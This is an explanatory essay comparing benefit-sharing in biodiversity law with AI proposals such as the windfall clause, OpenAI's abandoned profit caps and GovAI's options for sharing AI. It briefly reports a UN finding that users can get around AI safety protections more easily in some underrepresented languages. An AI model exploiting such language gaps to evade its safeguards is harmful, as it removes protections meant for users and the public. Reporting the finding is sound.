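# Sharing the benefits of AI: the windfall clause, its successors, and what biodiversity law had already learned

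## What is benefit-sharing, in biodiversity law and in AI policy?

Benefit-sharing means passing on part of the money, knowledge or access gained from a resource or technology to people who would not otherwise receive it. In biodiversity law, it has been a treaty aim since 1992 and concerns the gains that companies and researchers make from the genes and biochemistry of plants, animals and microbes. More recently, AI policy researchers have proposed something similar for the gains from advanced AI. People in both fields are asking who should gain when a few firms in a few countries profit from something in which many others have a claim or a stake.

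### From common heritage to national property

For most of history, collectors took seeds and cuttings wherever they found them, and nobody expected them to pay. Rulers tried to guard only a few valuable species, as China did with the silkworm. Lawyers call this "common heritage". *Farmers' Rights and Digital Sequence Information* (Wynberg, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) notes that it suited farming communities, where people swapped seed and improved their crops together, so no one could say who had invented a variety.

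The users of genetic resources gained property rights before the providers did. In 1961 a group of industrialised states agreed to give plant breeders exclusive rights over new varieties. Biologists learned to recombine DNA in the 1970s, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium. A company could now collect a wild organism for free and hold exclusive rights to what it developed from the organism. Most of the world's biodiversity is in developing countries, while companies and institutions in developed countries do most of the research on it. *Designing Regulatory Frameworks for Access to Genetic Resources* explains that companies in developed countries also held most of the patents, because patents are expensive to obtain.

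Critics called the practice biopiracy. *Biological Diversity in the Patent System* acknowledges that the word is politically contested, but its core meaning is fairly clear. It refers to seeking a patent on a product that began with other people's organisms or knowledge, without asking their permission or sharing the proceeds.

The stock example is the rosy periwinkle of Madagascar. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Study*, technicians at the American drug company Eli Lilly extracted two compounds from the plant in 1954, vinblastine and vincristine, and the company obtained a patent for isolating them. Lilly had taken an interest in the periwinkle because people traditionally used it against diabetes, and only later did tests suggest it could treat cancer. The two compounds became drugs for childhood leukaemia and Hodgkin's disease, which in the 1960s still killed most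 of the people who had them. Swissinfo counted at least 15 companies earning millions of dollars a year from producing the compounds, and reported that Madagascar received no share of the profits. Abena Dove Osseo-Asare, then an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, discussed the case in a lecture covered by the student newspaper Synapse (2019). She said that healers, communities, scientists and companies all contribute to a drug, "but they benefit differently".

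Desai (2015), one of Lilly's patent lawyers, argued in *Practical Considerations Regarding TK* that periwinkles grow widely and that writers from Pliny the Elder to Chaucer had publicised their uses for centuries. Pliny and Chaucer are weaker evidence than they seem, because they knew the European periwinkles and not the Madagascan one. But it is still hard to decide whether Madagascar is owed anything, and for what, because traditional use concerned diabetes and the cancer finding came out of a laboratory. Madagascar might be owed for the plant, for the hint that the plant was worth testing, or for neither, and any rule for sharing the profits has to settle which.

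Developing countries at first responded by arguing that plant genetic resources should be shared. In 1983, at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), they secured a non-binding agreement that these resources were the heritage of mankind, by which they meant breeders' improved varieties as well as wild plants. Industrialised countries were willing to keep collecting wild plants on those terms but would not open up the improved varieties. The developing countries therefore reversed their position and claimed ownership of the raw material, since the products made from it would be owned. By 1991 the FAO had made the common heritage subject to each state's sovereignty over its own plants. Hopes of large revenues from rainforest drugs also contributed to the change, though later analyses suggested that these hopes were considerably inflated.

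### The Convention and the Nagoya Protocol

This new claim of ownership became part of a treaty originally meant to address the loss of species and habitats. The UN Environment Programme convened a first group of experts in November 1988. The drafters who followed them in 1989 had instructions to consider "the need to share costs and benefits between developed and developing countries" (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2011). Governments adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) in Nairobi on 22 May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Rio Earth Summit two weeks later. It took effect at the end of 1993 and now has 196 parties, not including the United States.

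The CBD aims to conserve biological diversity, to use its components sustainably, and to share fairly and equitably the benefits that come from using genetic resources. The third aim was included largely in exchange for the other two. Wynberg and colleagues describe how countries of the global South used their leverage as the main holders of biodiversity to demand that, in return for companies' access, industrialised countries transfer technology and share what the companies earned. Some scholars have called the result a "Grand Bargain".

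The Convention on Biological Diversity sets out the terms of benefit-sharing in *Article 15. Access to Genetic Resources*. Under the article, states have sovereign rights over their natural resources, and each national government decides who may have access to its genetic resources. In return, governments must try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses. They must also take measures aimed at sharing research results and the benefits of commercial use with the country that provided the material.

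Much of the field's vocabulary comes from this article and the practice around it. A genetic resource is material from a plant, animal, microbe or other organism that contains functional units of heredity and has actual or potential value. The provider is the country or community that supplies it, and the user is the researcher or company that works with it. Under Article 15, a provider country must either be a country of origin, where the organism lives in the wild or where farmers developed it, or have acquired the material in accordance with the CBD. Prior informed consent is the provider's permission, which the user must get before access, after explaining what the material is for. Mutually agreed terms are the contract between the two, including what the user will share and with whom. Monetary benefits are payments such as fees and royalties. Non-monetary benefits are everything else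 of value that a user can pass on, such as training, research results, or a place for the provider's scientists in the project. The whole arrangement is called access and benefit-sharing, or ABS.

The duties in Article 15 fall on states, and the drafters softened them with phrases like "as appropriate". A drug company owes a provider nothing under the CBD itself, only what a national law or a contract requires. By the mid-2000s only a handful of governments had adopted any rules on benefit-sharing, according to Van Vooren and Gevrenova in *Resolving Access and Benefit-Sharing from biodiversity*. They are lawyers who advise life-science companies and are critical of much of what came next, but the slow adoption they describe also explains why the parties went back to negotiate.

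The result was the Nagoya Protocol, which governments concluded in 2010 and took effect on 12 October 2014. By Van Vooren and Gevrenova's count, 142 parties have ratified it and countries have adopted more than 130 national ABS laws. The Protocol made both sides' obligations more specific. A government that wants to require consent has to provide clear rules and a written decision within a reasonable time. The countries where users are based have to support compliance with the provider's rules. This matters because the sample has usually left the provider's territory by the time a product earns money.

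The Protocol also defines "utilization", which in the text printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Nagoya Protocol* (2025) means research and development on the genetic or biochemical composition of the material. A firm that studies the biochemistry of the vanilla plant to develop a new product is therefore a user, while a firm that imports vanilla to flavour ice cream is only trading in a commodity.

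Neither treaty defines "fair and equitable" or "benefit-sharing". Elisa Morgera, a scholar of international law who has spent much of her career on that gap, calls benefit-sharing a "diffuse legal phenomenon" in *The need for an international legal concept of fair and equitable benefit-sharing* (2016). Legal scholars have studied it mostly in connection with genetic resources, but the phrase has spread into international texts on mining, forests, water, tourism, the sea and farming without anyone settling its nature or limits. In *Fair and Equitable Benefit-sharing in International Law* (2024), Morgera attributes the spread to the phrase's "intuitive appeal as an optimistic frame". That seems right, and it is a reason for some caution, because parties can all agree to share fairly while disagreeing about what they owe one another.

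The Protocol covers at least two relationships. One is between states, where the user's side shares benefits with the country that provided the resource. The other is with the indigenous and local communities within a state who hold a resource or know its uses. The Protocol's text is weaker on the second. Where communities hold the resource itself, what they receive depends on the rights their country's law gives them over it. A government can thus win its claim against a foreign company while a healer whose knowledge started the research gets none of the money.

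### The idea in AI policy

The first proposals for sharing the benefits of AI concerned profits that no company had yet made, whereas developing countries complained about genetic resources after companies had spent decades collecting them. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the AI idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, developed it into a proposal called the windfall clause. Cullen O'Keefe presented the clause in a talk in June 2019 and published it with colleagues in a 2020 report on distributing the benefits of AI "for the common good".

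An AI company that adopted a windfall clause would commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits it made, with the share rising as the profits rose. The clause involves no provider or sample, and the company's duty would depend on how much it earned, regardless of whether it had taken anything from anyone.

Later work widened the subject from company profits to access across borders. In 2025 the same centre, now known as GovAI, defined international AI benefit sharing as efforts that help countries get access to the economic and wider social benefits of AI, and get it sooner. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes three forms these efforts can take: sharing the resources that go into AI, such as computing power and data; widening access to finished AI systems; and transferring some of the proceeds. The first two correspond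 roughly to non-monetary benefits in biodiversity law. Unlike royalty payments, some of these ways of sharing AI could create security problems and raise certain global risks.

GovAI's definition is much looser than the one in the CBD. Under the CBD, a particular use of a particular resource triggers the duty to share, and the benefit goes back to whoever provided the resource. GovAI's definition has no specific trigger, and the recipients could be any country that would otherwise get less. Because it is so loose, it is easier to endorse but harder to hold anyone to.

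### Three grounds for sharing

*Justice, equity and benefit-sharing under the Nagoya Protocol*, a working paper by Morgera, uses the treaty to separate the different notions of justice that benefit-sharing might serve. For comparing biodiversity law with AI policy, a rough division into three grounds for sharing is enough. These grounds often appear together in the same document, but they lead to different conclusions about who should receive what.

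One ground for benefit-sharing is payment for something taken. If a company made its product from a country's plant or a community's knowledge, it owes them part of the proceeds, much as it would owe any other supplier. This is the plainest reading of Article 15. The claim does not depend on wealth. Australia runs its own access rules and can ask for a share just as Madagascar can, while a very poor country has no claim if nobody is interested in its organisms. The amount owed should reflect the size of the contribution, which makes cases like the periwinkle hard.

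Another ground is fairness or need. On this view, people should share in a large gain because they are poor, or because leaving them out would be unjust, whether or not they contributed to it. This is part of the reasoning in the CBD, whose preamble calls economic development and the eradication of poverty the "first and overriding priorities of developing countries". It is more central in AI policy. GovAI lists inclusive growth and sustainable development first among the usual motives for benefit sharing. Its second motive, helping low- and middle-income countries to determine their own technological course, also belongs mostly here. The windfall clause fits best here too, since a company's duty to share grows with its profits. However, need alone does not determine who must pay. A poor country's need is as much a reason for a rich government to give aid as for an AI company to give up profits.

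The remaining ground is a bargain for cooperation, in which one side shares because it wants something the other could withhold. The Grand Bargain of 1992 exchanged access to biodiversity for money and technology. GovAI's third motive is similar, in that countries with advanced AI might share it to strengthen partnerships on AI governance, and the US government in particular might do so to further its economic and security interests. The advantage of a bargain over an appeal to fairness is that both sides have a reason to keep it. But it lasts only as long as each side needs the other, and it offers little to a country with nothing to withhold.

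Payment for something taken is central to benefit-sharing in biodiversity law, but it is not among the motives GovAI lists for sharing the benefits of AI. One could still argue for it in AI, for instance on behalf of the people whose writing and pictures companies used to train models.

Who gets the money depends on the ground for sharing it. Suppose Eli Lilly had set aside a tenth of its profits from the periwinkle drugs. If the money were payment for something taken, it would go to Madagascar, and perhaps to the healers who used the plant. If it were given on grounds of need, it might go to the poorest countries anywhere, or to children with leukaemia whose parents could not afford vincristine. If it were part of a bargain, it would go to whichever country owned the forest the company wanted to search next.

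## How would the windfall clause work?

The windfall clause would be a contract in which an AI company (the signatory) agrees to donate profits to a separate body (the distributor), which would spend them for the public good. Signing would be voluntary, as are company payments to the Cali Fund, the UN fund for sharing benefits from genetic data.

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues set out the design in a short paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019). O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues expanded it into a report of the same name (2020), with a legal analysis and a long list of objections to their own idea. They were not very confident that companies ought to adopt the clause, but they thought that any companies that were going to sign should do so soon. A company that doubts it will ever earn trillions of dollars loses little by promising some of them away. Once it expects to earn that much, it has a strong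 reason to refuse.

### What a signatory would owe

The schedule of payments, called the windfall function, works like income tax, with each higher rate applying only to the profit above its threshold. Unlike most tax thresholds, these move with gross world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, so a profit counts as a windfall only if it is large relative to the world economy at the time. "Profit" means the combined pre-tax income of the company and its subsidiaries.

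The rates below are a preliminary proposal from O'Keefe and colleagues. The dollar thresholds use the IMF's projection of world GDP in 2026, $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates (*World Economic Outlook*, 2026).

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | In dollars, for 2026 | Rate on profit within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
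| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

The 1% band mostly serves as practice for larger payments. Its rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and a signatory that had made small payments for years would find it harder to tell a court that it never meant to be bound. Large payments start only when profits exceed 1% of world output. A company with profits of 2% of world output would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, a hundredth of the next 0.9% and a fifth of the last 1%, or about 10% of its profits in total. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their report, they knew of only one company above the lowest threshold, the state oil company Saudi Aramco. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output.

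The AI boom has since pushed Nvidia's profits over that threshold. Nvidia makes chips for training and running AI models, and its net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four such quarters would total $261.2 billion, or 0.207% of world output. If Nvidia had signed the clause, it would owe nothing on the first $126.3 billion and 1% of the remaining $134.9 billion, which is about $1.35 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of its profits.

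This is probably a little low, because the clause counts income before tax and net income is measured after tax. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the same quarter, which is before tax but leaves out items such as investment gains. On that basis it would owe about $1.84 billion. The choice of measure for the world economy matters more. The IMF also values world output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, and gets $222.8 trillion. Against that figure, Nvidia would owe $384 million on its net income. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed using estimates from a designated body such as the World Bank, but a contract would have to name the measure as well as the body.

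Nvidia would reach the 20% band at profits of $1.26 trillion, nearly five times its current rate. Its net income doubled in the past year. If it kept doubling every year, which few companies could manage, it would get there in a little over two years. Just below that threshold, it would owe only about $11 billion, less than 1% of its profits. A company could therefore become the most profitable in history without paying much under the clause.

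Nvidia is also an awkward example, because most of its money comes from selling chips. The clause was meant for firms that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall. If only AI developers signed, it would not cover their suppliers' profits.

OpenAI would owe nothing, because a company without profits is in the 0% band. The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, that the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Even if all of OpenAI's revenue were profit, four quarters of $10 billion would make about $40 billion, less than a third of the lowest threshold. A company can become extremely valuable and influential long before it owes anything. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that a function based on market value looked "especially promising", because managers cannot easily lower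 market value without upsetting shareholders. But a loss-making company might then owe money it did not have.

### Who would hold the money

*The Windfall Clause* left open who would distribute the money and sketched three possible distributors. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to make grants to the projects that improved welfare most for the money. A Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, perhaps under a board of governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives.

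If a trust divided Nvidia's $1.35 billion equally among everyone alive, each person would get about 16 cents, which might not cover the cost of sending it. O'Keefe and colleagues give an example in which a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars), and owes $488 billion. That would be roughly $50 a year for each of ten billion people. They also cite estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell that several health programmes do more good per dollar than handing out cash, and conclude that equal payments should be at most part of the plan.

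To keep the money safe, *The Windfall Clause* suggests requiring several managers to approve each grant and barring them from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country. In the United States, usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its funds, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. The paper therefore also suggests giving an outside party a contractual right to monitor the managers and sue them.

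### Why a company might sign, and whether the law would let it

A signatory might gain goodwill from customers and find it easier to hire researchers who care how their employer behaves. The windfall clause report cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. This is weak evidence that a promise to share very remote profits would have the same effect.

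Political protection seems a better reason. A government may be less inclined to seize or heavily tax a company that has already promised to share, and other countries expecting a share would object if it did. The authors found a precedent in the Belgian Congo. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga had made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb and feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

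These benefits would start at signing, while the cost would come much later or never. *The Windfall Clause* estimates the cost for a hypothetical firm that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments have an expected present value of $649 million. For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million that year (all figures in 2010 dollars).

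Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the standard method divides by 1.1 and gives an expected cost of about $1.08 billion. The result depends far more on the assumed probability and start date than on the formula. If the same payments had a 10% chance of starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $207 billion.

The legal argument depends on this cost being low. Directors of an American company must act in the company's best interests. "The Windfall Clause" mostly analyses Delaware law, because many of the largest companies are incorporated there. Delaware courts give directors wide discretion, even over spending with intangible benefits. But gifts must be reasonable, and judges look for guidance in the tax code, which limits a company's deductible donations to 10% of its taxable income. A windfall payment could exceed that limit.

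O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the decision by what the directors could expect when they signed. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005. Earlier that year, investors had valued the company at only $100 million. Zuckerberg eventually made more than $5.3 billion from the options before tax. That would be absurd pay for running a company of that size, but the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them. The analogy helps, but Facebook got Zuckerberg's work in return, and what a signatory gets is less definite.

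*The Windfall Clause* also raises the possibility that signing the clause could be lawful while paying under it breached the directors' duties. It suggests that a Delaware court would let the payment go ahead, to protect a distributor that had done nothing wrong, and that shareholders would have about three years from signing to bring a challenge. It acknowledges that courts might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract. The argument has also weakened since 2020, because a board signing today would find it harder to describe enormous AI profits as remote.

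### Would a clause make the AI race safer?

Bova, Müller and Harack offer companies another reason to sign in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). They argue that companies racing to build powerful AI would take more care if losing the race did them less harm, and that a windfall clause would reduce that harm. Their argument uses a mathematical model of AI races that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016.

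The players are companies competing to be the first to build AI that would transform society. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety takes time, so a company's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. "Enmity" measures how much a company minds losing to a rival. At 0, the company values a rival's victory as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

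When the companies know one another's capabilities, the leader's best level of safety is its lead over the next company divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, its rival could overtake it.

Under a windfall clause, part of the prize goes to good causes whoever wins. If the losers value those causes more than they value a rival's profits, they mind losing less, and everyone has less reason to cut corners. How much companies mind giving up some of their profit depends on what they think of the causes. The model includes a second measure for this, "donation enmity", also on a scale from 0 to 1.

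The paper's main example has two companies, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. Without a clause, the formula gives a 23% risk of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities. If both companies pledge the whole prize, neither has any reason to rush and the risk falls to zero. Each then does better with the clause than without it, as long as donation enmity is below about 0.42, so they could dislike the donations almost as much as losing to each other and still want to sign.

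Bova and colleagues found that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. With more competitors, closer capabilities or greater enmity, a company expects so little from the race that it would accept even a clause that funded causes it somewhat disliked. Companies often found it easier to agree on a clause late than early, before anyone knew who was ahead. But a company that had signed early would rarely want to drop the clause once it learned its position, although the leader might want to negotiate a smaller pledge. They conclude that an early promise would be credible.

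That conclusion depends on some strong assumptions. In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal leaves the race as it was. The model also has only one winner, a disaster hurts all the companies equally, and no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. The conclusion also depends on the winner actually paying. A company in the middle of a dangerous race may well prefer to have a clause, but once it has won safely, the danger is over and it still owes the money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might renege, and they hope that companies would gain enough from a clause to find ways of binding themselves to it.

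The pledges in the model are also much larger than those in the table above. If the leader again has an advantage of 0.2 and donation enmity is 0.3, the companies would have to pledge 68% of the prize to remove the risk of disaster. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' windfall function, a signatory would always pay less than half of its profits in total, and a company earning 2% of world output would pay only about 10%. In the model, a 10% pledge would raise this leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.43. The model therefore supports a much more demanding clause than the one O'Keefe and colleagues proposed.

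Competition law could be another obstacle. A reader commenting on *FHI Report*, the EA Forum post that announced the 2020 report, suggested that companies might sign on condition that their rivals did too, as a kind of mutual insurance. The post's author replied that this might raise antitrust problems. Bova and colleagues later assumed exactly this kind of clause, which binds nobody until everybody has signed.

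### Ways out of the promise

With trillions of dollars at stake, a signatory would have good reason to look for loopholes. It might book its profits in a subsidiary or sister company that had never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would deal with this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever earned. Under the American tax rules their paper describes, by contrast, a company could defer tax by keeping its earnings abroad. A signatory also could not lawfully empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because dividends have to come out of what is left after liabilities, and a binding clause would be a liability.

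A signatory might also try to avoid the clause by selling its AI to a company that had not signed. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes two-thirds of the profits. The sale price would count as profit, so the clause would apply to that too, and shareholders would lose by accepting less than $3 trillion. This reasoning works well for an open sale at full price. It works less well if the company's researchers and ideas gradually move to another firm with the same owners, because there may then be no sale to count. The authors do not claim to have closed every loophole, and they left the accounting rules, including how to treat reinvested profits, for later work.

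Some of the sharpest criticism concerned investment. In the comments on *FHI Report*, a reader called Larks pointed out that an investment returning 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% payment under the clause. The 50% rate would apply only to profits above a tenth of world output, and at the clause's lower 20% rate the same investment would still return 11%. But Larks was right that the clause would reduce returns, and the post's author agreed that it would discourage innovation to some extent.

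Investors might also prefer companies that had not signed, which would leave the more public-spirited ones short of money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested paying the distributor in shares and letting the company issue new shares with a stronger claim on the windfall. Larks considered a version in which new shares were entirely exempt from the clause. Under that version, a start-up's founders could sign at the beginning, raise nearly all their money afterwards through exempt shares, and reduce the part of the company under the clause to about 1%.

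Enforcement is harder still. A company that earned several percent of world output would be among the most powerful organisations on Earth, and it could fight any lawsuit for years or bribe and threaten officials. The authors suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the signatory in court. These measures might help against a company that still obeyed judges, but one that didn't would pose more serious problems than unpaid donations.

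Even if a signatory paid in full, the public would not have chosen the people who distribute the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes are often more legitimate, and they would let a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax replace the clause. They defend the clause mostly on practical grounds. It needs only a few companies to agree, whereas a tax needs a political majority, and a national tax mainly benefits the country that collects it. To make the distributor more legitimate, they suggest electing some of its managers or allowing individuals to challenge its decisions in court. But they also suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to encourage more of them to sign, which would make the distributor less legitimate. They acknowledge that the clause would not give the public any control over the AI itself.

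### OpenAI's profit caps

No AI company appears to have adopted the clause. The nearest case is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and set up a company in March 2019 to take money from investors. In its announcement, *OpenAI LP*, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. O'Keefe and colleagues, whose work OpenAI had helped to fund, discussed the caps as a possible variant of the windfall function. They saw an advantage in how directly caps deal with the problem of a few lucky shareholders becoming extraordinarily rich.

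OpenAI abandoned the caps before they had produced any money for the nonprofit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a change to ordinary shares in a May 2025 letter, *Evolving OpenAI's Structure*. He wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

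The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, reviewed the plan. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Their conditions mainly concerned safety and the nonprofit's control over the company, and neither insisted on a limit to investors' returns.

The trade may well be good for the nonprofit in most possible futures. Its shares are already worth a great deal, while under the caps it would have received nothing until investors had made enormous returns. But the windfall clause is meant for the extreme case, where the nonprofit is now worse off. Once investors had reached their caps, it would have received all further gains. Now roughly three-quarters of those gains would go to other shareholders, before counting any extra shares the nonprofit might receive.

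OpenAI could do this without defying a court because the nonprofit that had the right to the money above the caps also controlled the company, so the same board could agree to the change on both sides. A signatory could renegotiate a windfall clause in the same way unless the distributor was independent of it and willing to turn down a large offer. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that companies would become less willing to sign once they could see a windfall coming. OpenAI gave up its caps after six years, while it was still losing money.

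## What other ways of sharing AI's benefits have been proposed?

The windfall clause would pay out large sums only if a company earned far more profit than any company has so far. Other proposals would share things that already exist, such as chips, trained models and tax revenue. Claire Dennis, Sam Manning, Stephen Clare and colleagues examined these proposals in the 2025 GovAI report, grouping them into inputs, access and proceeds.

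### Sharing the inputs

Computing power, or "compute", is among the most expensive inputs, and comes from specialised chips that developers need both to train AI models and to run them. GovAI suggests that several governments could pool their computing power, as they pool money for particle physics at CERN, and set aside time on it for users in poorer countries. Alternatively, governments, philanthropists or the cloud companies themselves could subsidise computing for particular developers. Subsidised cloud access is easier to use than a gift of chips, because the recipient does not have to build a data centre, but it is also easier for the provider to withdraw.

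Skills and data are inputs to AI too. Rich countries or AI companies could pay for university partnerships and training centres, though the people they train may leave. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. GovAI describes public data trusts that would license material to AI developers for a percentage of the revenue. Of all the options in GovAI's report, this comes closest to biodiversity law's central principle of paying for what is taken. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, later went further. Its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries could control how others used their data and share in the gains.

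The main practical obstacle is that each input is of little use without the others. A country gains very little from chips if it has no engineers to use them, or from engineers if its electricity is unreliable. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. GovAI therefore recommends digital infrastructure as something rich countries could fund straight away, since it would be useful whatever happened to AI and carries few security risks. Chips are harder to share because they are scarce and governments that see AI as a source of national power do not want to give them away.

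### Sharing access to models

Most people can benefit from an AI system without building one. A company can give them access through an app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the company's model. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run the model. The company gives up some potential income by doing this, and users still have to pay for the computing.

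Governments could subsidise access, as donors already do with vaccines for poor countries. GovAI also suggests more export finance. The Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. Export finance is politically easy because the seller also gains, but a loan to buy a company's product is a rather weak form of benefit-sharing.

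Companies could also charge less in poorer countries. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. That was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, which was $1,145 a year or less. Netflix and many software companies already vary their prices by country because it makes them more money, but GovAI found no leading AI developer that did. It doubted that developers would cut prices much further, because some were already losing money and customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price. In August 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India, a cheaper, more limited plan that cost 399 rupees a month, or less than $5. Some developers also run programmes that give charities and other socially useful projects access to their models.

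Security is the hardest problem with sharing access. A company can monitor how people use a model through an API and cut off anyone who misuses it, but it cannot recall the model's weights once people have downloaded them. Access may also be most useful to people who already have good devices and technical skills, so a subsidy meant for the poor could mainly help software firms in their countries' capitals.

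### Sharing the proceeds

Money is more flexible than chips or model access, because the recipient can spend it on AI or on something more urgent. A windfall clause is one way for companies to pay. They could also expand their ordinary charitable programmes, though GovAI was unsure that this would be ambitious enough.

Governments could tax AI profits and spend the revenue on foreign aid. This would require no new institutions, but voters would have to support it. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Alternatively, companies and governments could pay into a global fund that makes grants in poorer countries. GovAI also describes an international version of an "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body would buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers and distribute the dividends across borders. Someone would first have to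 pay for the shares, but the body would then have the most to distribute when AI companies were doing best, which is probably also when AI would be disrupting other people's livelihoods most.

Another problem is who would receive the money. Equal shares for every country would give Tuvalu as much as India, while equal shares for every person would send most of the money to a few populous countries. Paying governments risks corruption, and paying individuals directly means outsiders decide how to distribute very large sums inside someone else's country.

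### Five general difficulties

GovAI raises five challenges to all these options. The first is that sharing may be redundant, because companies want customers everywhere, prices are falling, and by early 2025 people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. Cost was still a barrier then. Sending a million tokens (word fragments) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost $18, about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have since fallen a long way, which weakens the case for subsidising access.

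Cheaper access to AI may not be enough, though. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that adoption was growing unevenly, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). The panel later found that AI systems perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around the safety protections more easily in some of them, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. If the panel is right, a government with a limited budget might do more good by paying for language data and local testing than by paying for people's subscriptions.

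Sharing may also be very hard to achieve, because it requires several parties to make sacrifices and nobody can force them to keep their promises. Potential recipients would have good reason to be sceptical, since rich countries have missed their aid targets for decades.

A more serious objection is that sharing could increase the risks from AI. Wider access could help someone develop a biological weapon, for example. Sharing inputs could also create more competitors at the frontier, and the added pressure might lead developers to do less safety testing. GovAI accepts that these harms could outweigh the benefits in some cases. It suggests precautions such as having cloud providers check what customers do with shared computing power.

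Geopolitics limits what leading states will share. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and Japan and the Netherlands have cooperated on related controls. GovAI expects sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically. That is also when countries without AI would lose the most by being left out.

The remaining worry is coercion. A leading state could let another country's hospitals and ministries come to rely on its models, then threaten to cut off access unless that country changed an unrelated policy. Or it could restrict a technology that companies would otherwise have sold freely, and present an exemption as a benefit.

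Reducing the risk of misuse can make coercion easier. A provider that can monitor and withdraw access can cut off a terrorist, but it can also punish a government for how it votes at the UN. Publishing a model's weights gives recipients much more independence but leaves the provider with almost no control over misuse. A sharing scheme has to accept some of one risk to reduce the other, and how much depends on how dangerous the system is. An AI tool for diagnosing crop disease, for example, could probably go to everyone with few conditions.

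### Sharing in exchange for safety

Some proposals would share AI's benefits in exchange for cooperation on safety. The United States, for instance, could offer money, monitored access to its models or help with cyber defence to countries that adopted common safety standards and agreed not to spread dangerous systems. Cullen O'Keefe proposed a coalition along these lines in 2024. Without an incentive to join, a country with a small AI industry might stay out for fear that the rules would keep its industry small.

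Sharing might also make countries less inclined to race, as it does for companies in Bova and colleagues' model of a windfall clause. Sharing money makes losing less painful, but sharing technology could intensify the race by bringing a country that was far behind close enough to think it could win. GovAI cites work on AI competition in which this happens.

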